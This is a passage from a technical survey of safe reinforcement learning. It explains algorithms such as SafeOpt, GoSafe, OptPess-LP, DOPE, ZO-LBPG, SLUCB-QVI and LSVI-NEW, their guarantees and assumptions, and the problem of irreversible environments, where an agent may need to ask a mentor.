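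In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and its score was a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. A pair of gains counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than the initial pair (−0.4, −0.4), which was stable but poor. This performance threshold was meant to exclude unstable controllers, on the reasoning that they score far worse over a long enough run. After 30 experiments SafeOpt had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no experiment had fallen below the threshold. A standard Bayesian optimizer would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

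The separate safety functions in the later paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues can measure, for instance, the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle during a run. A limit on such a minimum applies to every moment of the run if repeated runs of the same controller are nearly alike. In a test with a nonlinear controller, a version without the safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting.

The first drone experiment set the confidence bounds at a constant width of two standard deviations. As Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, a constant width roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole sequence. A normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3% of the time. If all 30 trials had been at the edge of the certified set, with independent errors, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would have been about 50%. Trials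 further inside the set carry less risk. All 30 trials were safe, but the theorem did not guarantee this.

### Controllers that SafeOpt cannot reach

SafeOpt uses only the parameters of a run and its final scores, not the states in between. As Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe*, it therefore models safety as a function of the parameters alone and assumes that nobody can intervene once a run has begun. It can try only controllers that it has already certified, so it cannot reach a better group of controllers separated from them by unsafe parameter settings.

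The GoSafe algorithm certifies pairs of a controller and a starting state. Each pair also serves as a backup, because a robot that reaches that state can switch to that controller and stay safe. This lets GoSafe try controllers it has not certified. It monitors the state during the run and switches to a backup when the robot nears the edge of the region where backups are known.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. GoSafe first ran ordinary SafeOpt for 20 experiments, then spent 100 more learning which states it could recover from. In the global search that followed, most new controllers triggered the backup, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A method that only discourages violations found a similar controller after 28 experiments in one run and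 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first and 7 in the second. GoSafe's recovery stage requires starting the pendulum in states the algorithm chooses, so a reset that always returns it to the same place is not enough.

### What a model of the MDP adds

SafeOpt and GoSafe can learn about one controller from another only because the kernel links similar parameters. This works well with two gains, but an MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and no learner can try more than a tiny fraction of them. However, these policies overlap because they pass through the same states. An episode under one policy shows where certain actions lead and what costs they incur, which also provides information about every other policy that uses those actions.

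Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, exploit this overlap in an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, which all lie between 0 and 1. It does know the budget b and one strictly safe policy π⁰, whose expected total cost c⁰ is below b. Before each of K episodes, it goes through four steps:

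1. For every state, action and step, average the observed costs, rewards and next states. After N visits, each average is within β = √(Z/N) of the true value, where Z = log(16|S|²|A|HK/δ) and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For N = 0, use N = 1.
2. Add (1 + H|S|)β to each estimated cost. This gives a pessimistic cost, which is highest for actions that the learner has rarely tried.
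3. Add a bonus to each estimated reward, also proportional to β. This gives an optimistic reward, which draws the learner towards the same rarely tried actions.
4. Among all policies with a pessimistic expected cost of at most b, run the one with the highest optimistic reward. But if the pessimistic cost of π⁰ itself is still (b + c⁰)/2 or more, run π⁰.

The factor 1 + H|S| makes the certificates valid. One β covers the error in the cost. Each of the |S| transition probabilities can also be wrong by β, and arriving in a different state can add at most H to the cost of the remaining steps, so H|S|β covers the errors in the transitions. The raised costs, summed over an episode, outweigh both kinds of error, so if the confidence bounds are correct, the true expected cost is no higher than the pessimistic cost for all policies at once. The proof doesn't need an induction from a seed or a Lipschitz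 constant. Wendl and colleagues use a penalty of this kind with neural networks.

Step 4 seems to require a search through all policies. OptPess-LP avoids it with occupancy measures. The occupancy measure q_h(s, a) of a policy is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. A policy's expected cost is the sum of q_h(s, a) · c_h(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, which is linear in q. The learner can therefore look for the best q by solving a linear program, where r̄ is the optimistic reward, c̄ the pessimistic cost and p̂ the estimated transition probability:

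maximize Σ q_h(s, a) · r̄_h(s, a)

subject to Σ q_h(s, a) · c̄_h(s, a) ≤ b

and Σₐ q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p̂_{h−1}(s | s′, a′) · q_{h−1}(s′, a′) for every state s and step h > 1

The last condition makes the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of arriving there. Also, no q may be negative, and the values at step 1 must match the starting distribution. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s at step h. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ policies, the program has only 200 unknowns.

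Liu and colleagues note that an MDP with one state and one step per episode is an ordinary bandit, and this simple case shows how OptPess-LP begins to explore. Suppose a transmitter has a slow service that costs 0 and a fast one that costs 1 and earns more. The budget is 0.5, and π⁰ always uses the slow service. With K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Z is about 15.7. OptPess-LP runs π⁰ for roughly the first 1,000 episodes, until the pessimistic cost of π⁰ falls to 0.25. The untried fast service then has a pessimistic cost of about 7.9, so the linear program allows its use with a probability of about 3%. As measurements accumulate, this probability rises towards 50%, the probability under the best safe policy.

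Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the K policies has a true expected cost above b. They also bound the regret, which is the total expected reward that the learner loses compared with running the best safe policy in every episode. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K, the regret is at most of order

H³/(b − c⁰) · √(|S|³|A|K).

The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K. Earlier algorithms also reached this rate, but their total constraint violation could grow like √K.

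OptPess-LP competes with the best safe policy overall, whereas SafeOpt competes only with the best action in its safely reachable set. OptPess-LP can do this because its constraint applies to an average. A policy's total cost in an episode is at most H, so a learner can try any policy, even a terrible one, if it does so rarely enough and runs π⁰ the rest of the time. Uncertified policies therefore never prevent it from reaching better ones. A constraint on the worst moment of each run doesn't allow this, because a learner that tries a crashing controller with even 1% probability will crash with at least that probability.

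### Getting past the safe baseline sooner

Liu and colleagues gave no experimental results. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept running the safe baseline for very long stretches. High penalties on unfamiliar actions discourage the trials that would reduce those penalties.

Bura and colleagues' own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimistic cost and the reward bonus and adds a second kind of optimism. Its linear program chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. These probabilities could make the policy's estimated cost too low, so they have to prove that the penalty in the pessimistic cost is at least as large as any error from this choice. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy DOPE runs then has an expected cost within the budget. The regret bound is smaller than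 that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √|S|, or 10 for a problem with 100 states. In the proof, this improvement comes from confidence bounds that are narrower for unlikely transitions.

DOPE also starts by running the baseline, for on the order of |S|²|A|H⁴/(b − c⁰)² episodes. One of the test problems was a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. In each of 10 steps, the transmitter could use a fast or a slow service, and it was allowed to use the fast one an average of 5 times per episode (b = 5). The baseline used it once on average (c⁰ = 1). The formula gives about 550,000 episodes before constants and logarithmic factors, even though the problem has only 21 states.

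In 20 simulated runs on this problem, DOPE's regret began to grow like √K while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. Neither algorithm ran a policy whose expected cost exceeded the budget. A third algorithm, which was not pessimistic about costs, learned fastest but exceeded the budget substantially.

### Small steps in policy space

OptPess-LP and DOPE keep separate counts for every state, action and step, which is impossible for a language model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ZO-LBPG, a method that does not need these counts. It is designed for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's responses and training adjusts the model to produce responses they prefer. ZO-LBPG changes the policy in steps small enough that every policy it runs still meets its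 constraints.

The policy has d adjustable parameters, θ. Its expected helpfulness V(θ) should be as high as possible, while each of m measures of harmlessness must on average stay above a threshold. Let αᵢ(θ) be the margin by which the policy meets constraint i. The method increases

B(θ) = V(θ) + η Σᵢ log αᵢ(θ),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier that pushes the policy away from the boundary.

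A long step could still jump over the barrier. If an update moves θ by a distance s, a margin falls by at most vs + Ms²/2, where v is an upper confidence bound on its rate of change in that direction and M is a known limit on its curvature. The method therefore requires

s ≤ α̲ / (√(Mα̲) + 2v)

for every constraint, where α̲ is the lower confidence bound on the margin. Under this rule no update can use up more than half of α̲. For example, with α̲ = 0.2, v = 0.5 and M = 5, the step can be at most 0.1 long, and the margin falls by at most 0.075.

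A margin that halved at every update would still shrink towards zero. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues assume that near any boundary, some direction improves all the nearly violated constraints at once, at no less than a certain rate. Under this assumption, they prove that the barrier keeps every margin above a fixed positive value.

The algorithm has to estimate the margins and gradients from yes-or-no judgments. Evaluators judge whether single responses are acceptable, which gives an estimate of each margin. To estimate the gradients, the method also runs slightly altered policies, each at a distance μ from θ in a random direction, and asks evaluators to compare their responses with those of the current policy. These altered policies are also trials, and they could be unsafe even when θ is safe. If a margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, an altered policy's margin is at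 most Lμ smaller, so the method chooses μ to keep Lμ to no more than half the floor. This applies SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule to policy parameters.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the method runs during T updates meets all constraints, including the altered ones. Here δ is the failure probability of a single update, whereas in SafeOpt it covers the whole run. To keep the total at 5% over 2,000 updates, the user has to set δ to 0.000025. The bounds widen slowly as δ shrinks, because their width depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ. With three constraints, the part of the width due to random sampling is about 1.5 times as large as with δ = 0.05.

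Other requirements are harder to meet. The user must know a starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. They must also know limits on how quickly the policy's probabilities change with θ, and the formula that links the quality of a response to the chance of a favourable judgment. The method must also be able to generate two responses from the same random seed, which makes comparisons less noisy. With three constraints, the guaranteed floor is at most about 0.00001η. The number of human judgments grows like ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the target accuracy. For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, that is over 300 billion judgments before constants and logarithmic factors.

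Chen and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints, and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. In the language model, they trained only an added component with 8 parameters. Computer models simulated the evaluators in both tests. They compared the method with a primal-dual algorithm, which raises the penalty on a constraint after the policy has violated it.

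| Test | Method | Policies after an update that violated a constraint | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, little noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.052 |
| | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 |
| Artificial, more noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.048 |
| | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 |
| | Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 |

The barrier method also kept all its altered policies within the constraints. It raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method raised it to 2.94.

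These results support the practical method more than the theorem, because the experiments must have used much narrower confidence bounds than the theorem's. In the low-noise artificial test, the starting margins were 0.52 or less. With the standard formula for human judgments, the sampling part of the theorem's bound alone would have exceeded 40, so all the lower bounds would have been negative.

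### What the resets assume away

A learner can explore within an episode or across episodes. A delivery robot that looks down two corridors to find the right door explores within an episode, because it uses the information before the episode ends. A learner explores across episodes when it runs a policy that may do badly now in order to choose better policies later. Maximizing reward in the current episode is enough to produce exploration within it, but exploration across episodes needs a deliberate incentive, such as the bonus in OptPess-LP. Certifying whole policies is a way to make exploration across episodes safe. The learner takes its risks by choosing between policies, and the reset removes the physical effects of each choice before the next one.

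Without resets, the two kinds of exploration merge. A rover on Mars cannot be reset, so each experiment begins where the last one ended. If the rover drives into the crater, its next policy has to start there, and a certificate that assumes the original starting point no longer applies. Extending the episode to cover the rest of the mission does not solve this, because before the rover set off, the learner would have to certify everything it might do.

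Relying on resets is a more serious problem when the safety constraint limits only expected cost. Bura and colleagues warn that their method gives no guarantee for individual runs, and that a power system could spend a small fraction of the time in states that trip its breakers. Their regret and safety theorems still assume that the next episode begins as usual. That is reasonable for a transmitter that has used its fast service too often, or for a language model that has given a bad answer in a test. But a drone that crashes in one run out of a hundred may have no next episode, even if its average cost is within the budget. SafeOpt can rule out the crash by constraining the drone's smallest distance to an obstacle. However, it can then no longer try uncertain policies occasionally, so it loses the guarantee of approaching the best safe policy.

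## The case for certifying actions when every state has a safe one

Another line of work applies the bandit constraint to every single step and certifies actions one state at a time. At each step h of each episode, the agent in state s_h must choose an action a_h with

c_h(s_h, a_h) ≤ τ.

Here c_h is an unknown cost function with values between 0 and 1, τ is a known threshold, and h now counts the steps of an episode from 1 to H. With a single state and one step per episode, this is the safe bandit constraint with the sign reversed, because low values are now safe.

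In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) present an algorithm that meets this constraint at every step with high probability and still approaches the best safe policy. They assume the agent knows a safe action in every state. Berkenkamp and colleagues had made this assumption only for external conditions, not for states that the agent's own actions produce.

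### Linear MDPs

An agent with a huge number of states cannot measure every action in each of them. Amani and colleagues therefore work with a linear MDP, in which a list of d known numbers, the features φ(s, a), describes each action in each state. Costs, rewards and transition probabilities are all linear in these features:

c_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ v_h

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ θ_h

p_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ μ_h(s′)

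The agent has to learn v_h, θ_h and μ_h. Since v_h is the same in all states, a cost measured in one state gives information about costs in the others. If an action with features (1, 0) costs 0.2 and one with features (0, 1) costs 0.8, then an action with features (0.5, 0.5) costs 0.5, whatever the state. Its probability of leading to each next state is also the average of the other two actions' probabilities. In a linear MDP, the expected future reward of any policy is linear in φ(s, a) too, so the agent can estimate it by regression.

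### How SLUCB-QVI chooses actions

The algorithm of Amani and colleagues is called SLUCB-QVI, for Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration. It starts with a safe action a₀(s) for every state and that action's exact cost, τ_h(s), which is below τ. To decide which other actions to allow, it splits φ(s, a) into a multiple m of the safe action's features and a remainder x at right angles to them. By linearity, the first part costs exactly m · τ_h(s). The agent has to estimate only the cost of the remainder, and it allows the action if

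m · τ_h(s) + v̂ᵀx + β · u(x) ≤ τ.

Here v̂ is a least-squares estimate from the costs observed so far, u(x) is large when x points in a direction the agent has rarely tried, and β sets the width of the confidence bound. The left side is the highest cost consistent with the data. For a₀(s), m = 1 and x = 0, so the safe action always passes and the allowed set is never empty.

Among the allowed actions, the agent picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward. Algorithms without safety constraints also add a bonus for uncertainty, which ensures that the estimates are at least as high as the best achievable reward. Here the usual bonus is too small, because the best safe action may not be in the allowed set yet. SLUCB-QVI multiplies the bonus by

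κ_h(s) = 2H / (τ − τ_h(s)) + 1.

This factor works only under a further assumption, star-convexity, which means that in each state, every point on the straight line between the safe action's features and any other action's features must also correspond to an available action. The agent can then choose an action part of the way from the safe action to the best one. Suppose τ = 0.5, the safe action costs 0.1, and the confidence interval for the best action's cost is 0.1 wide. The upper bound on the best action's cost is then at most 0.6. An action 80% of the way towards it has an upper bound of at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the agent may choose it. The larger bonus makes up for the reward lost in the other 20%. With H = 3, κ is 16.

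Star-convexity lets the agent reach new safe actions from a known one, as nearby actions do for SafeOpt. Amani and colleagues give an example with two safe actions whose features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An agent that knows only that the first is safe can repeat it forever without learning anything about the second's cost. If the whole line between them is available, the agent can move gradually from the first to the second. Since cost is linear, it stays below τ all along the line between two safe actions, so no unsafe gap separates a₀(s) from a better safe action. Unlike SafeOpt, SLUCB-QVI can therefore compete with the best safe policy overall.

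A randomized version doesn't need star-convexity, because choosing between two actions at random has the same average features as an action between them. But it limits only the average cost, so with τ = 0.5 the agent could toss a coin between actions that cost 0.1 and 0.9 and exceed the limit half the time.

### The regret bound and a gap in its proof

The theorem of Amani and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every action is safe and the regret R_K over K episodes satisfies

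R_K ≤ 2H √(T log(dT/δ)) + (1 + κ) β √(2dHT log(1 + K/(dλ))).

Here T = KH is the total number of steps, κ is the largest value of κ_h(s), and λ is a constant that stabilizes the regression. Since β is of order dH, the bound grows like κ√(d³H⁴K), ignoring logarithmic factors. The safety requirement therefore multiplies the regret bound of the corresponding unsafe algorithm by κ, which is large if the known safe actions are close to the threshold.

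The bound shows how regret grows, but it is too loose to be informative for a run of realistic length. Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI in simulations with d = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000 and τ = 0.5. For these values the bound exceeds 89,000 even with the smallest β the theorem could allow, while the total reward cannot exceed 30,000 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes. In the simulations, they treated β as a tuning parameter. Averaged over 20 runs, SLUCB-QVI had no violations, while an unsafe algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward had some. Raising that multiple reduced both its violations and its reward.

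Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found an error in Amani and colleagues' regret proof for SLUCB-QVI. The proof needs a limit on how many different reward estimates the algorithm could produce. Amani and colleagues took this limit from work on unconstrained problems, where the agent always maximizes over the same actions. In SLUCB-QVI, the allowed set depends on the data, and a small change in the set could change the estimate a great deal. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that star-convexity prevents such jumps, and repair the bound with an extra factor of √log(1/τ). The error does not affect the proof of safety.

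### Why the proof needs no way back

The safety proof is shorter than SafeMDP's. If the confidence bounds are correct, every allowed action has a cost of at most τ. The agent always has an allowed action and always picks one, so every step is safe. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, which matter only for reward.

The assumption of a safe action in every state makes this possible. SafeMDP has to check returnability because a safe state may lead only to unsafe ones, as cell 3 of the corridor does. The assumption excludes such corridors, along with any other trap that makes a future violation unavoidable. If cell 3 also had a safe "stay" action, the assumption could hold there, and SLUCB-QVI could go through the one-way door without checking for a way back. The agent might then be stuck in cell 3 and lose some reward, but only until the reset before the next episode.

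Amani and colleagues argue that the assumption is often realistic, because the safe action can be a company's current strategy or a cautious choice far from the threshold. That is plausible for a company that can always go back to its old prices. It is less plausible for a car already going too fast to stop before a wall, because every available action ends in a crash. If the cost covers only the current step, accelerating towards the wall may have looked safe until then.

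### When states can be unsafe too

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, drop the assumption that every state has a safe action. They point out that an agent can treat each step separately only if no action can lead it into an unsafe state. In their setting, the cost c_h(s, a, s′) also depends on the next state. An action is unsafe if it could lead to a next state for which the cost exceeds the threshold, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe.

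Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, plans backwards from the end of the episode. It allows an action at step h only if two conditions hold:

1. The pessimistic cost is below the threshold for every possible next state.
2. Every possible next state is in the safe set for step h + 1, which means that it has at least one allowed action of its own.

In the corridor, cell 3 has no allowed action because its only move enters cell 4. LSVI-NEW therefore forbids the door from cell 2, except as the last move of an episode, when the reset comes before the agent has to move again. SafeMDP would never allow the door because it requires a way back, whereas LSVI-NEW requires only a safe way to continue until the reset. LSVI-NEW can also handle random moves because it checks every possible outcome.

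The agent must know which next states are possible, though not how probable they are. Shi and colleagues explain that an agent that overlooks a possible unsafe state could enter it, while one that wrongly treats an unsafe state as possible might never try the best action. The agent also needs a seed, a policy under which every possible state and transition is safe and has a known cost. This requires less than having a safe action in every state, because the seed covers only states that the policy can reach. The regret theorem also assumes star-convexity and that similar choices have similar rewards and similar consequences later in the episode.

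Pessimism about later steps can block a good action now. An agent may know the exact cost of the best first action and still have to avoid it because it is unsure about the states that follow. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about safety at the current step, at later steps and at the first step. With high probability every step is safe, and the regret is at most of order

dH³ √(dK) / Δ_c,

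apart from logarithmic factors. The margin Δ_c is the threshold minus the seed's highest cost at any step, minus an allowance for how much the cost of one action can vary between its possible next states. With a threshold of 0.5, a highest seed cost of 0.1 and an allowance of 0.3, Δ_c is 0.1. If the allowance reached 0.4, the bound would be meaningless. The regret theorem is therefore of little use when an action usually goes well but occasionally ends in disaster, although the safety theorem still holds.

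Shi and colleagues also prove that, if K is large enough, every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

max{ dH√K / (16√2), H / (24Δ_c²) }

on some problem. They conclude that the dependence on Δ_c is necessary. This is true only in part, because the term with Δ_c does not grow with K. For d = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000 and Δ_c = 0.1, the two terms are about 66 and 12.5. The lower bound shows that a small margin has some cost, but it leaves open whether the margin must multiply √K, as it does in the upper bound.

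### Finding the safe actions by trial

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) keep the assumption that every state has a safe action, but they do not tell the agent which action it is. Some violations are then unavoidable, so they limit the total amount by which costs exceed the threshold, without letting safe steps cancel unsafe ones. If the cost alternates between 1 above and 1 below the threshold for 100 steps, the total is 50, whereas it would be 0 if cancelling were allowed.

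Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, treats untried actions in the opposite way to SafeOpt. It judges each action by the lowest cost consistent with the data, so an untried action counts as safe until measurements show otherwise. The agent maximizes an optimistic estimate of reward minus a penalty for any amount by which this lowest cost exceeds the safety limit. The penalty's weight is at least k in episode k, so the agent soon avoids actions it has found to be unsafe. Wei and colleagues call this aggressive exploration because the agent takes most of its risks early.

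For linear costs, the total violation is at most of order H√(dK) and the regret at most of order √(d³H⁴K), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The violation bound therefore grows only tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold. The regret bound doesn't depend on a safety margin, because the agent never has to explore outwards from a known safe action. It also doesn't require star-convexity.

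In a simulation, an agent had to cross a 10 × 10 frozen lake with hazards, and each move had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Over 1,000 episodes, LSVI-AE reached about the same reward as an algorithm that ignored the hazards, with a far lower safety cost. A method that let safe steps cancel unsafe ones learned little. This kind of guarantee suits problems in which the agent can survive its early mistakes, but it does not protect a robot that the first violation would destroy.

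### Which assumptions later work drops

Roknilamouki and colleagues drop star-convexity but still require a known safe action in every state. Their example is a car joining a main road. It can wait for an approaching car to pass or accelerate and go first, but any speed in between would cause a collision, so the line between the two safe choices passes through unsafe ones. In place of star-convexity, they assume that the agent can vary the safe action slightly in every direction, by a distance ε in feature space, and that short lines towards the safe action exist near the safety threshold. If the safe action has a safety cost of 0 and ε is less than τ/√d, all these variations are safe. Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, first tries the variations at random until its allowed set is stable, and then continues much like SLUCB-QVI.

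In the car simulation, the agent never left its lane. However, a collision-avoidance module trained beforehand had already removed the actions that could cause a crash, so the agent had to learn only lane-keeping. Collisions are the hazard for which a safe action in every state is hardest to guarantee. The first phase was also much shorter than the regret theorem requires. With six features, three steps per episode and ε = 0.1, it should last more than 19,000 episodes of small variations, but the longest in the experiment was 2,000.

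*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less. Its algorithm, SVAE, requires only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. It doesn't need a safe action in every state, a seed or a list of possible next states. However, it allows violations, as LSVI-AE does, and works only with finite numbers of states and actions, S and A. SVAE applies the same backward rule as LSVI-NEW but optimistically, keeping an action until the data show that its cost is too high or that it has led to a state with no candidate actions left. The total violation is at most of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors. If every unsafe cost exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the total grows only like a power of log K.

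Traps are possible again in this setting, and the agent has to discover them by falling in. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a state whose only two actions both exceed the threshold by 0.1. Under Zuo and colleagues' measure of difficulty, ruling out this action takes about (100 + 100) / 0.01 = 20,000 trials, before constants and logarithmic factors. They prove that on simple tree-shaped problems, every reliable method needs at least this order of trials. In 20,000 trials, the agent would enter the bad state about 200 times and depend on the reset to get out each time.

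## The case that irreversible environments require outside help

An agent that learns to avoid a bad state by entering it 200 times needs 200 resets. Without resets, it would be stuck the first time it entered a trap. Some theorists conclude that no learner can both stay safe and perform well in such an environment without help. They accept the bandit proofs, but point out that a bandit learner can always try something else after a bad trial. An agent that can't do this has to get the information from another source, such as a person it can ask.

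Even a small risk at each step eventually ruins an agent that cannot be reset. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the calculation. If the agent enters an irreversible state with probability εₜ at step t, the probability that it has not yet done so after t steps is

(1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − εₜ₋₁).

An agent with a constant risk of 0.1% per step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. It has a chance of surviving forever only if its risk shrinks quickly. For example, if the risk at step t is 1/(t + 2)², counting from t = 0, the agent survives forever with probability 1/2. To reduce its risk like this, it has to find out without trying them which actions are irreversible.

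### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a single choice, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action takes the agent to Heaven, where it receives a high reward at every later step, and the other takes it to Hell, where the reward is always low. The agent cannot leave either place, and it cannot tell from anything it observes beforehand which action is which.

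Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. Action 1 leads to Heaven in world A and to Hell in world B, while action 2 does the reverse. The agent picks action 1 with probability p and spends the next 1,000 steps where it lands. Its expected loss compared with the best policy is 1,000(1 − p) in world A and 1,000p in world B. At least one of these is 500 or more for any p, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss of less than half the achievable reward. A bandit learner with the same two actions would try both and lose one round's reward.

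The agent could also have a third action, waiting, which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that waits forever never enters Hell, but it loses half the reward it could have had in Heaven. Waiting provides no information about the other two actions, so an agent that must be safe in both worlds can never stop waiting.

Most theory of reinforcement learning excludes the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming resets, or by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Judging the agent only by how well it acts from wherever it has ended up also excludes the problem, though less obviously. By that standard, an agent caught in a trap where all its remaining actions are equally bad performs perfectly. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed to do well by this standard in sufficiently general environments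 eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why an agent that tries everything does not survive

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general version of this claim. They consider all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments in which the rules change over time. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment ν,

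V*_ν(hₜ) − V^π_ν(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1.

Here hₜ is everything that happened before step t, V^π_ν is the expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*_ν is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. This condition is weak, because an agent in a trap satisfies it as soon as it does as well as is still possible there.

The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption that, in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, any event E either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible once there is no recognizable situation that the agent keeps returning to where a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed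 or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation and compare it to being a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen, because an agent in the real world that cannot even harm itself has lost most of its freedom to act.

The proof depends on possibilities that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent jumps off a certain kind of ledge exactly n times in its life, although it keeps coming across such ledges. Some computable environment matches the true one until jump n + 1 and gives the maximum reward forever after it. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it never makes that jump in either. At each later ledge in the second environment, jumping would have a value of 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent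 must therefore jump infinitely often, and it must likewise keep trying every other computable course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. If each jump destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

This applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as possible. SafeMDP assumes that the safety function and the effects of its moves never change, so it can rule out that the same move will turn out differently next time. It also aims for something weaker than asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent in a dangerous environment should have a different goal, not that all learning is fatal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he may have missed something wonderful by never finding out.

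A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, can also decide to stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, another attempt would be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should give up. Giving up prevents endless exploration, but the agent may then miss the change in reward.

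Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, it performs at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control in about 7% of steps. The theorem guarantees only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, so the agent could still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief about what is best.

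### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, cover every step by making the avoidance of catastrophe the objective itself. At each step t the agent sees an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who then acts according to a fixed policy πᵐ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs, and its regret is

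R_T = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

An average would hide the danger, because an agent with a payoff of 0.99 at each of 500 steps has an excellent average but a less than 1% chance of getting through all of them. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. An agent that knows it will run for longer can be more careful from the start, although its regret cannot be expected to fall during a run. The number of questions must also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

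The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new input, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

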